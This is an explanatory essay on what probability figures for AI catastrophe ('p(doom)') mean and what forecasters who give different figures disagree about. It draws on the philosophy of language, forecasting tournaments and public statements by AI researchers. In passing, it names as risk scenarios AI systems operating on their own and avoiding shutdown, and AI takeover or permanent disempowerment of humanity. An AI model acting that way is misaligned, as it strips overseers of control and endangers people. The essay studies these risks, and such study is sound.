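# What probability statements about AI catastrophe mean, and what forecasters who give different figures disagree about

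## Two forecasters, two figures: the question and the notions it needs

People who discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence often put a number on them, such as a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, a 1 percent chance, or one close to zero. Philosophers of language and of probability study what such sentences mean, usually with everyday examples such as whether it will rain tomorrow or where a friend is. Their theories differ on what two people with different figures disagree about, and on whether either can be mistaken. The Canadian newspaper L'Express, citing a 2023 New York Times article, traces the term "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", to a Boston programmer who used it in 2009. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, it started as an inside joke among the rationalists, a largely online community with a long interest in AI risk. Harford (2026), in *The problem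 with P(doom)*, calls it "suddenly mainstream".

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, disagree. Ana says, "There is a 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100." Ben answers, "No, it is 1 percent." They mean the same date and the same event, that no humans are left alive. In ordinary discussion, people often mean different things. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of the things "p(doom)" can mean: the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that everyone dies shortly after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), supposing that it arrives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that some speakers also count permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation as "doom".

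Ana's and Ben's figures differ by a factor of 20, which is modest by the standards of real forecasts. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and practised forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with a strong record on other questions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reports these medians and adds that an expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th percentile differed by a factor of at least 100. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since revised) reports that in March 2026 the mean estimate on the prediction platform Metaculus for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, with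 about 3 points of that from AI.

### What a theory should explain

The exchange leaves three impressions. First, Ana and Ben seem to disagree. Ben's "No" is a natural thing to say, and it would be strange for Ana to reply that they are both right. Second, each seems entitled to give a figure. Each has looked at some evidence and says what it seems to support, and nobody expects them to know everything relevant before they speak. Third, it seems that at least one of them can be wrong, and perhaps both are, since 20 and 1 cannot both be the right figure. A theory of what Ana's sentence means should account for disagreement, entitlement and error together, or explain why one of them is an illusion.

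Everyday talk with "might" produces the same impressions. In one example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality*, Katie says that Laura might be in the living room. Julia knows that Laura left for Hungary that morning and tells her so. Katie concedes that she was wrong, though nothing she knew when she spoke ruled out the living room. In another example, Ian is playing hide-and-seek and says that Mara might be in the kitchen, since he and Eliza have not checked there. His reasoning is good, but Mara, listening from the closet, judges that he is wrong, and that also seems correct. Julia and Mara know the answer, whereas Ben does not know whether AI will cause human extinction. He has only weighed the evidence differently, so if Ana is wrong, the reason cannot be that Ben already knows the outcome.

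All three impressions are hard to account for at once. If Ana's sentence is about her own confidence, or about the evidence she has, then she is clearly entitled to it. But Ben is then talking about his own confidence, and the two of them no more contradict each other than two people do when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". Someone making such a statement could also be wrong only in the unusual case where she misreads her own mind.

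The sentence might instead be about a probability of extinction that is the same for every speaker because it is fixed by the world itself, or by all the evidence there is. Then 20 and 1 do conflict, and one of them must be false. But Ana has no way to look this number up, and careful people do not usually assert flatly what they have no means of finding out, so her entitlement to make the claim is now in doubt. As a compromise, the sentence could be about the evidence that Ana and Ben have between them. They would again be disagreeing about the same thing, but Ana should then not have given her figure until she had heard what Ben knows.

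Another option is to deny that a p(doom) can be wrong. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that every p(doom) measures somebody's confidence, that it only has to fit with that person's other degrees of confidence, and that it therefore "can't be wrong about the world". It is true that no outcome would refute Ana, since she gave survival 80 percent and so ruled out neither outcome. But the essay also includes a comparison that supports the opposite view. It describes a roomful of cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the probability of heart failure anywhere from 0.1 to 99 percent. Readers conclude, as they are meant to, that some of the cardiologists are not fit to practise. One could reply that cardiologists, unlike forecasters of extinction, can be checked against records of similar patients. That difference is real, but readers reach their conclusion from the spread of the figures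 alone, without consulting any records. Someone who denies that Ana or Ben can be wrong still has to explain why their figures leave the same impression.

### The working notions

A proposition is something that is true or false depending on how the world is. "It will rain in Leeds tomorrow" expresses one. Philosophers model a proposition as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be, so the rain proposition is the set of all worlds in which it rains in Leeds tomorrow. "AI causes human extinction by 2100" also expresses a proposition. It is much less clear whether "There is a 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100" does, because it is hard to say what would make the chance 20 percent in one world and 1 percent in another, though we can easily say how a world with the extinction differs from one without it.

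A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. *What is "p(doom)"?* illustrates it with a sports match. A spectator who thinks team A is 20 percent likely to win might accept odds of 4 to 1 against that team, even if the two sides have never met. A stake of 1 on team A wins 4 with probability 0.2 and loses 1 with probability 0.8, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, and neither side of the bet has an advantage. At Ben's 1 percent, the fair odds would be 99 to 1. Bets illustrate what a credence is meant to capture, but they are an imperfect measure of it because some people enjoy gambling and others hate it. Bets on extinction are also useless in practice, since nobody could collect the winnings.

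Credences are coherent when they obey the rules of probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives in Kolmogorov's formulation. No probability is below 0, whatever is bound to be true has probability 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Ana gives extinction 0.2, so she must give 0.8 to its not happening, and Ben, who gives it 0.01, must give 0.99. Both are coherent. The rules constrain how a person's credences fit with one another but, except for what is certain, don't determine which credences to start from.

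An epistemic modal is a word such as "might", "must" or "probably" that a speaker uses to say what some information leaves open or supports. Someone who sees no sign of Julie's car in the parking lot and says "Julie must have gone home" means that the evidence supports this, not that the laws of nature forced Julie to go home. Likewise, a person can say that Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) may be true and may be false without supposing that arithmetic could go either way. Our present knowledge leaves both open. What is epistemically possible varies from person to person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a woman who has not seen her grandmother's itinerary can truly say that perhaps her grandmother is in Venezuela, but a cousin who has just heard that the trip is off cannot. Ana's "there is a 20 percent chance" looks like "probably"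 with a number attached, so theories of epistemic modals bear on her dispute with Ben.

The information in question is an information state, a body of information that philosophers model as a set of open possibilities, usually with a probability measure that spreads a total weight of 1 over them. Suppose a detective has five suspects and no reason to favour any of them, so each gets a weight of 1/5. She then learns that the butler was in the gazebo at the time of the crime, which rules him out and raises the other four to 1/4 each. It might have been the cook as long as the cook is still on the list, and it must have been the cook once no other suspect remains. We can describe Ana and Ben in the same way. Each has many possible futures still open, but the futures in which AI causes extinction by 2100 have a total weight of 0.2 in Ana's state and 0.01 in Ben's.

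When the detective crossed out the butler she was using conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the supposition of another. The usual definition is

P(C|A) = P(C and A) / P(A), provided that P(A) is greater than 0.

A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6 and on an odd number with probability 1/2. The probability that it lands on 1, given that it lands on an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. For the cook, 1/5 divided by 4/5 gives 1/4. The same formula can apply to a figure like Ana's. If she thinks that AI could cause extinction only after superintelligence arrives, and that the probability of its arriving by 2100 is 50 percent, then her 20 percent implies a 40 percent probability of extinction given that it does arrive by then.

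### Three things a probability can be

The number in such statements can measure a feature of the world that does not depend on what anybody thinks, as when a physicist says that a particular radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years. It can measure how strongly some evidence supports a proposition, as when someone says that, given the geological data, California will probably have a major earthquake this decade. Or it can measure a person's confidence, as when someone who is unsure about this week's weather in Canberra says that it will probably rain. These examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some philosophers think that one of these notions is basic and the others reduce to it. The three can certainly have different values in the same case. If a fair coin has already landed under a cup, the result is no longer a matter of chance, but a bystander's evidence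 still supports heads to degree one half, and a gambler with a hunch may be 90 percent confident of heads. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defines p(doom) as a subjective probability, meaning a person's confidence. This is surely right as an account of where the figures come from, but it does not settle what Ana's sentence states, just as a witness who says that a car was red is relying on memory but making a claim about the car.

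Philosophers also disagree about how closely confidence should follow evidence. Bayesians model belief as credences that change with new evidence. The most permissive Bayesians require only that a person's credences obey the rules of probability and that she revise them by conditional probability, as the detective did. On that view, Ana and Ben could have all the same evidence, differ by a factor of 20, and both be rational. The opposite extreme is the Uniqueness Thesis, on which a body of evidence allows exactly one rational credence, so at least one of them would have reasoned badly. Most positions lie in between.

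### Why counting does not settle it

Some disagreements about probability can be settled by counting. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If Ana and Ben disagreed about that figure, they could settle it by going back to the same records and redoing the sums.

The simplest frequency theory defines the probability of a feature in a group of actual cases, the reference class, as the share of those cases that have it. A coin tossed exactly once then has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. Human extinction by 2100 is also a single case, so its probability would also be 0 or 1. Ana's 20 percent, Ben's 1 percent and every other figure strictly between 0 and 100 percent would be false whatever happens. That is hard to accept, because people often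 give middling probabilities to unrepeatable events, such as the presidential election in a given year. Nobody thinks a forecast of 60 percent must be false just because the election happens only once.

The natural remedy is to put the event in a larger class of similar events, but then we have to choose the class. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that a single event belongs to many reference classes and gets a different probability from each. Car insurers can group a driver with others in the same city, or narrow the group by age and type of car. The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* suggests that their estimates might shift by about 20 percent with the choice of data, which is tolerable. For AI extinction, people have tried the extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, none of which has much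 to do with whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. *AI as Normal Technology* grants that the difference from car insurance is one of degree, since no reference class is ever simply the correct one, but the difference is very large.

*A Unifying Perspective* denies that this is a problem, because it treats probabilities as the predictions of models. That may be right, but Ana and Ben could then be using different models, and we would have to decide which model to trust in order to choose between their figures. Treating probability as a degree of confidence rather than a frequency doesn't avoid the problem either. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, the philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that it affects every interpretation of probability when the event is a one-off. A forecaster still has to decide whether AI extinction is a case of new technology going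 wrong, of a catastrophe for a species or of a change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different number.

The lack of precedent is only part of the difficulty in estimating the risk of AI catastrophe. Astronomers can estimate the risk that an asteroid will end civilisation, although no one has seen that happen. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can model how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, and extend the curve to sizes that nobody has recorded. With AI the unknowns are about technological progress and governance, and no comparable theory connects what researchers have observed with the outcome in question. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the 2026 republication of the newsletter's essay, judges the newer estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. Ana and Ben can show each other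 their reasons, but they have nothing like the impact data from which two astronomers who disagreed could recalculate the curve.

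## When different figures amount to a disagreement

Ana and Ben agreed on the event and the date before they compared figures. People rarely do this in conversation, so they can give different figures while holding the same opinions. Suppose Cora puts p(doom) at 20 percent and Dev puts it at 1 percent. Cora means that by 2100 AI will either have killed everyone or have permanently taken control of the future away from people. Dev means extinction only. If asked for details, both might give 1 percent to extinction, 19 percent to a future in which people survive but never regain control, and 80 percent to everything else. They would then have the same credences but be reporting different parts of them. Adding a condition can produce a third figure from the same credences, as when Ana's 20 percent became 40 percent on the supposition that superintelligence arrives.

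Different definitions can explain a gap between two figures only if the higher figure is for the wider event. Extinction is one of the outcomes that Cora counts as doom, so no one can coherently think extinction more probable than doom in her sense. If Dev had given 30 percent to extinction alone, against Cora's 20 percent for extinction or loss of control, clarifying the definitions would have revealed a larger disagreement. Likewise, extinction by 2050 cannot be more probable than extinction by 2100. When the higher figure is for the wider event, the definitions may account for the gap, provided that both people give enough probability to the outcomes that only one of them counts.

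Many well-known figures are for different events. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites several of them together as signs of a consensus. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20 percent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". In a 2023 survey of researchers, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, assuming someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". The longer quotation in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) shows that his figure includes harm from people, organisations and states as well as from the AI itself. Bengio gave the same number as Ana, but he did not specify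 extinction. Someone who agreed with Ben's 1 percent for extinction could also accept Amodei's estimate without contradiction.

The wording of a survey question can also affect the answers, though it is hard to say how much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) took a question from the 2023 survey of researchers, about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and put a version of it to an audience at Harvard. The researchers' median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, while the audience's mean before the event was 50.5 percent. The Harvard version added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which may have led people to set aside any attempt to slow AI down. But the gap may also reflect that the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered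 more than two years later. Wording cannot explain the spread among the researchers, who all read the same question. Their mean was three times their median, which implies that some of them gave figures far above the rest.

### Noncotenability and joint accuracy

*Assessment Sensitivity* (MacFarlane 2014), a book about whether truth can be relative, distinguishes having a disagreement, which is something people do, from being in disagreement, which is a state they can be in without knowing it. Two people could argue for an hour without being in disagreement if each mistakes what the other thinks. The ancient Greeks and the ancient Indians were in disagreement about whether to burn or bury the dead before any traveller told them so. MacFarlane describes several varieties of this state and asks which of them each dispute contains, rather than which disagreements are "real".

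One kind of disagreement is noncotenability. Ana disagrees with Ben's attitude in this sense if she could not coherently adopt it without giving up some attitude she already has. MacFarlane's example is two weather reporters, Ned and Ted, whose credences in rain tomorrow are 0.7 and 0.8. Both expect rain, but neither could adopt the other's credence and keep his own. A person with both credences would be willing to buy a ticket that pays $1 in the event of rain for 80 cents and sell it for 70, and so would lose 10 cents whatever the weather. Credences of 0.2 and 0.01 in extinction are noncotenable for the same reason.

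Noncotenability is a weak condition, however. Credences of 0.20 and 0.21 are noncotenable, and so are liking a man and hating him, even if nobody is mistaken about the man. *The three main doctrines* lists an estimate of 80 percent by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks in 2023, up from 20 percent in 2021. If he was answering the same question both times, his two attitudes are noncotenable, but he may have learned something in between. People can also disagree in this way without giving different figures, as an agnostic and an atheist do. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, found two speakers who reject any probability of AI doom as invalid on the grounds that AI doom has neither precedents nor known mechanisms. Someone who refuses to form a credence for that reason disagrees with both Ana and Ben. Noncotenability explains why Ana and Ben seem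 to disagree, but not why at least one of them seems to be wrong.

The relevant kind of disagreement is what MacFarlane calls preclusion of joint accuracy, in which the accuracy of one attitude rules out the accuracy of the other. An attitude is accurate, roughly, when its content is true in the circumstances that matter to it, which can include who has the attitude and when. Suppose Andy thinks "I am eating a sandwich" and David thinks "I am not eating a sandwich". Neither could adopt the other's thought and keep his own, but they may both be accurate, because each thought is about the person thinking it. Now suppose Andy has his thought at 2 p.m., and at 3 p.m. David thinks "Nobody was eating a sandwich an hour ago". One person could consistently think both things at once, but Andy's and David's thoughts cannot both be accurate, because both are about 2 p.m.

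"Rules out" is surprisingly hard to define. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane (2006) used the working test that one party accepts a proposition, the other rejects it, and the two cannot both be accurate. He also found a counterexample. At noon, Mary accepts that the number of flies in the room is odd or even. At midnight, Tom rejects the same proposition. They pass the test, because Tom's rejection could not be accurate in any circumstances, but they don't disagree, because she was thinking about noon and he about midnight. In the later book, MacFarlane leaves "rules out" undefined and relies on an intuitive grasp of it.

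Whether Ana's and Ben's credences preclude joint accuracy depends on what makes a credence accurate. MacFarlane's definition can't be applied to credences without changes, because it ignores the difference between 0.2 and 0.01. Both credences have the same content, that AI causes human extinction by 2100, so the definition makes either both accurate or neither, depending on whether that content is true.

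One could say instead that a credence is accurate when it matches the correct value. If the correct value is an objective chance, or the support that all the evidence in existence gives to extinction, at most one of the two figures can match it. If it is the support given by the forecaster's own evidence, Ana and Ben may both be accurate, as Andy and David may both be right about their lunches. Accuracy could also come in degrees, so that a credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the event happens and to 0 if it does not. Ben's figure will then be more accurate than Ana's if humanity survives and less accurate if it dies out, but both can be fairly accurate. MacFarlane holds that the accuracy of claims using words such as "likely" depends on who is assessing them.

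Some ordinary judgements about probability do seem to involve more than noncotenability. In an example from the 2006 paper, two research groups, unaware of each other, study the same epidemic with different evidence. One concludes that the disease likely came from birds. The other concludes that this is not likely and that it probably came from spores in the soil. A reader of both reports would say that they conflict, and MacFarlane expects the groups to agree when they meet rather than protest that each was only describing its own data. Neither group need have been careless. MacFarlane points out that two people can have contradictory but equally warranted beliefs about something as objective as the age of the earth, if one of them has misleading evidence. Ana may therefore be entitled to her figure even if it is wrong.

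### A gap that outlasts a shared definition

A gap between forecasters that comes only from wording should close when they all answer the same carefully defined question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that they diverged sharply over the probability of catastrophic outcomes, although their median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial". It suggests resolving such disagreements through adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they differ. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried this with AI risk in April and May 2023.

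For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Everyone forecast the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, or the population stayed below 1 million, for at least a million continuous years beginning before 2100. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive with a working economy would not count.

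The median sceptic spent 80 hours over eight weeks on reading, discussion and video calls, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, which narrowed the gap between them from 250-fold to about 167-fold. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to something outside the project, the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

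The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether the evaluation organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average. Ana and Ben could likewise agree on nearly everything that will happen in the next few years and still disagree widely about 2100.

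The groups gave much closer figures when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. The median sceptic gave 30 percent and the median concerned participant 40 percent. Their dispute about 2100 therefore seems to be more about how soon very capable AI will arrive and whether it would kill nearly everyone than about whether AI could do lasting harm. But similar figures for such a broad class of outcomes are weak evidence of agreement. One person might reach 30 percent by expecting widespread misery and another by expecting extinction, in which case their agreement would be only verbal, like the conflict between Cora and Dev.

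The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from cases in which less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. They were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann that explains why these starting points matter. Rational Bayesians who begin with identical credences, and who have common knowledge of one another's current credences and rationality, must have identical current credences. The participants still disagreed after exchanging forecasts for weeks, so at least one of these conditions did not hold. Different initial credences are the obvious explanation, although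 members of each group may also have doubted the other's judgement.

The project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common such gaps are. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the institute's larger 2022 tournament, with incentives to share the best arguments, also failed to move either side much. Disagreements can persist outside AI too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

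### Likelihood, certainty and plausibility

People who define the event in the same way may still mean different things by the number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argues that some of the disagreement over AI risk comes from conflating likelihood, certainty and plausibility. Lohn also reports that the institute's team, which published a peer-reviewed account of the collaboration in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), now thinks that alternatives to probability deserve more weight.

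He illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. How certain can you be that a star will come up? You know of one star among six sides, so 1/6. How plausible is a star? Only two sides are definitely blank, so 4/6. How likely is it? One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so you might say 1/3. Lohn records such a state of evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. "Belief", in the technical sense he takes from the mathematics of evidence, is C. Plausibility is whatever the evidence against leaves open, 1 − N. To get a probability he leaves ignorance out:

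p = C / (C + N)

The same probability can therefore come from very different triplets. Lohn's example is the concerned group's initial 0.25, which he describes as a figure for extinction although the question also covered collapse. It could stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0], in which case there is no ignorance and Belief, Plausibility and probability are all 0.25. It could also stand for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], since 0.001 / 0.004 is 0.25. Belief is then only 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997, so the expert has almost no evidence of a coming catastrophe but can hardly rule one out. Two people with these triplets would give the same figure and still disagree in the sense of noncotenability, because nobody could coherently hold both assessments of the evidence.

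The formula is questionable because it gives the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75] a probability of 1, although three quarters of the assessment is ignorance. Another rule would split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which would give [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] a probability of about 0.5 instead of 0.25. It is also unclear whether we need to go beyond probability to distinguish well-founded figures from poorly founded ones. *Deliberation and confidence change* distinguishes a person's credence in a claim from their confidence in that credence, and mentions proposals that tie confidence to how firmly the credence would resist new evidence or to how much evidence lies behind it. Two forecasters could both have a credence of 0.25, one after studying thousands of similar cases and the other after reading a single article, and the second would change her mind much more easily.

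Confusion between Belief and Plausibility could arithmetically produce the whole gap between the sceptics and the concerned group, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Suppose every participant had the triplet [0.001, 0.75, 0.249]. If the sceptics reported their Belief and the concerned group reported Plausibility, the answers would be 0.001 and 0.25, which are the initial medians. However, superforecasters are practised at giving probabilities, and the two groups had eight weeks in which to notice that they were answering different questions. The answers about the next thousand years are stronger evidence against the explanation. People know even less about the next millennium than about this century, so Belief and Plausibility should be at least as far apart there, yet the two groups' medians were 30 and 40 percent.

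Lohn also shows that the groups could have had the same Belief and meant their figures as genuine probabilities. With [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group, his formula gives 0.001 and 0.25. The groups would then find the case for catastrophe equally weak but disagree about how strong the case against it is, which is a substantive dispute rather than a verbal one. The size of the gap would also depend heavily on the formula, because splitting the ignorance evenly turns the same triplets into probabilities of about 0.25 and 0.5, a twofold difference instead of a 250-fold one.

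Lohn accepts that an analyst cannot know which triplets the participants had in mind, since nobody asked them. He wants policymakers to also ask anyone who offers a probability how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. He infers from the groups' arguments that the concerned participants would have high values for C and the sceptics high values for N. If he is right, the two groups differ in their Belief as well as in their probabilities, and better vocabulary would not make them agree.

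## Reporting one's confidence and asserting a probability

Surveys ask people for their own probability, so it is clear what the answers report. In conversation, Ana can express her 20 percent in several ways. "My credence in extinction by 2100 is 20 percent" is a credence report. "There is a 20 percent chance of extinction by 2100" is a bare probability statement, which mentions nobody's beliefs. Between them is the hedged statement, "I think there is a 20 percent chance of extinction by 2100." The same state of mind would normally lead Ana to say any of these, and Ben learns much the same about her from each. But if he objects, the claim he is disputing depends on which one she chose.

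### Telling the forms apart

Suppose Ben replies, "That's false." If Ana has reported her credence, he is accusing her of lying or of misjudging her own mind, and he might cite her saving for her grandchildren's retirement as evidence. If she has made the bare statement, he is rejecting the figure, though he may accept that she sincerely believes it. If she has made the hedged statement, he could mean "No, you don't," which is about Ana, or "No, there isn't," which is about extinction. The second reading is much more natural. Likewise, someone who says "I think the shop is closed" is usually talking about the shop, and adds "I think" to show that she might be mistaken.

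The evidence for the two statements differs in the same way. Ana's bets, her plans and what she tells close friends are all evidence for or against her credence report. A psychologist who knew nothing about AI could confirm that report, but would be little help with the bare statement, which needs evidence about AI, such as how fast the systems are improving and whether anyone knows how to control them. If Ben asks Ana why she thinks there is a 20 percent chance, she will also talk about AI, so in practice people defend a hedged statement much as they would a bare one.

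Suppose Dev wants to pass on what Ana said. If he repeats her credence report word for word, he will be talking about his own credence. He has to say "Ana's credence is 20 percent", which he can do whatever he thinks himself. He can repeat the bare statement unchanged, but he then commits himself to the figure unless he adds "according to Ana". He has to reword the hedged statement, as he did the credence report, by changing "I" to "she".

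A fourth test is to put the sentence after "suppose" or "if". Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, points out that "Suppose it is raining and I do not know that it is raining" is a good request, which we can follow by imagining rain that the speaker has not noticed. "Suppose it is not raining and it is likely that it is raining" is hard to understand, and so is a conditional that begins the same way. Similarly, we can follow "Suppose AI never causes extinction, but Ana is 90 percent confident that it will" by imagining that Ana is badly wrong. There is nothing to imagine in response to "Suppose AI never causes extinction, but it probably will". If "it probably will" were a remark about Ana's confidence, the second request should be as easy to follow as the first.

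The hedged statement passes this test, like the credence report. We can easily suppose that AI never causes extinction but Ana thinks it probably will. "I think" may only soften a claim when Ana is talking to Ben, but after "suppose" it has its literal meaning.

The test is less clear when the sentence contains a percentage. "Suppose the coin will land tails, although there is a 50 percent chance of heads" sounds acceptable, probably because "chance" can refer to a physical feature of the coin. Yalcin's examples use "likely" and "probably", which are harder to interpret that way.

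### Expressing a credence without mentioning it

Ben can learn Ana's credence from her bare statement even if the statement is not about her own mind. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, writing mainly about moral language, distinguished expressing a state of mind from saying that one is in it. Someone who says "It is raining" expresses her belief that it is raining, and her listeners learn that she has this belief, but she has talked only about the weather. If it is dry outside, what she said is false, whereas "I believe it is raining" would still have been true, because it is about her belief.

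Yalcin applies the distinction to epistemic modals. On the view he favours, a speaker who says that it might be raining expresses a state of mind that leaves rain open, without saying that she is in that state. His later *Bayesian Expressivism* discusses the corresponding view of probability talk, on which Ana expresses her credence when she says that there is a 20 percent chance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* lists similar accounts that philosophers have proposed for many other kinds of claim, including claims about knowledge, causation and even what is funny. The distinction alone does not settle whether Ana has also stated a proposition, since someone who says that it is raining both expresses a belief and states a proposition about the weather. Expressivists about probability add that Ana states no proposition, and they need a formal theory to make that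 view work.

*Epistemic Modals and Conditionals* (von Fintel 2003) quotes a dialogue by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that shows what goes wrong if we ignore the distinction. Winifred says, "If Pete called, he won", and Bennett asks whether she is sure. She replies that she is pretty sure, but she means that she is sure of her own state of mind, which doesn't answer his question about Pete. When Ben asks Ana if she is sure about the 20 percent, it would be just as unhelpful for her to say that she has thought it over and 20 percent is definitely her credence.

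Another of Yalcin's examples is also evidence against the idea that such statements describe what some group of people knows. Suppose that nobody has any evidence about whether there is lead on Pluto, and that in fact there is none. Asked whether it is true that there might be lead on Pluto, many people are inclined to say no. If the sentence described what people know, the answer should be yes, because nothing anybody knows rules the lead out. Yalcin's explanation is that we check the sentence against the information we have just been asked to take for granted, which includes that there is no lead. Not everyone will share the intuition, and someone who imagines being an astronomer without that information may well answer yes.

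Reading both forecasters' statements as credence reports would also make their dispute disappear. Write E for extinction by 2100. What each of them says is then true on the following conditions:

Ana: "My credence in E is 20 percent" is true if and only if Ana's credence in E is 0.2.

Ben: "My credence in E is 1 percent" is true if and only if Ben's credence in E is 0.01.

Both conditions can hold in the same possible world, so Dev could assert both without contradicting himself. The philosopher David Lewis, whom von Fintel also quotes, made a related point about conditional sentences. He asked how people could disagree or change their minds about such sentences unless the sentences had a fixed interpretation for speakers with different beliefs. If Ana's credence falls to 5 percent next year, her new report and her current one will both be true, and she will have no reason to retract the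 current one.

Ana and Ben disagree, though their reports do not conflict. Their disagreement may lie in their credences, which one person could not coherently hold at the same time, or in how their bare probability statements describe the world, if they describe it at all. This is why Ben can answer Ana's report of her credence with "I disagree" when "That's false" would be out of place. He doesn't doubt that Ana has that credence, but he disagrees with it.

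### What Evan Hubinger wrote, and what the press made of it

In September 2026 one such figure reached a very large audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the developers of AI sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "[W]e really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) embeds the reply in its original English. In a second post, Hubinger said that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

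The first of these sentences is a report of what "we" believe, and it contains no number. Ben could agree that AI could kill all humans, since he gives that outcome a probability of 1 percent. The second is hedged, and "personally" marks the change from what Hubinger's colleagues believe to what he believes. He gave a lower limit, so his words fit a credence of 11 percent or 90 percent. He supported the figure with remarks about the world, saying that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

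Many sceptical readers nevertheless treated the posts as reports of the researchers' confidence. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, describes people who explained Coxon's claim as a publicity campaign or a way to raise AI companies' share prices. Others argued that anyone who really believed it would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. These are reasons to doubt that the researchers believe the claim, but they don't bear on how large the danger is. Coxon had expected this response. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him insisting that it was not a marketing stunt and that senior people express the same fear in private.

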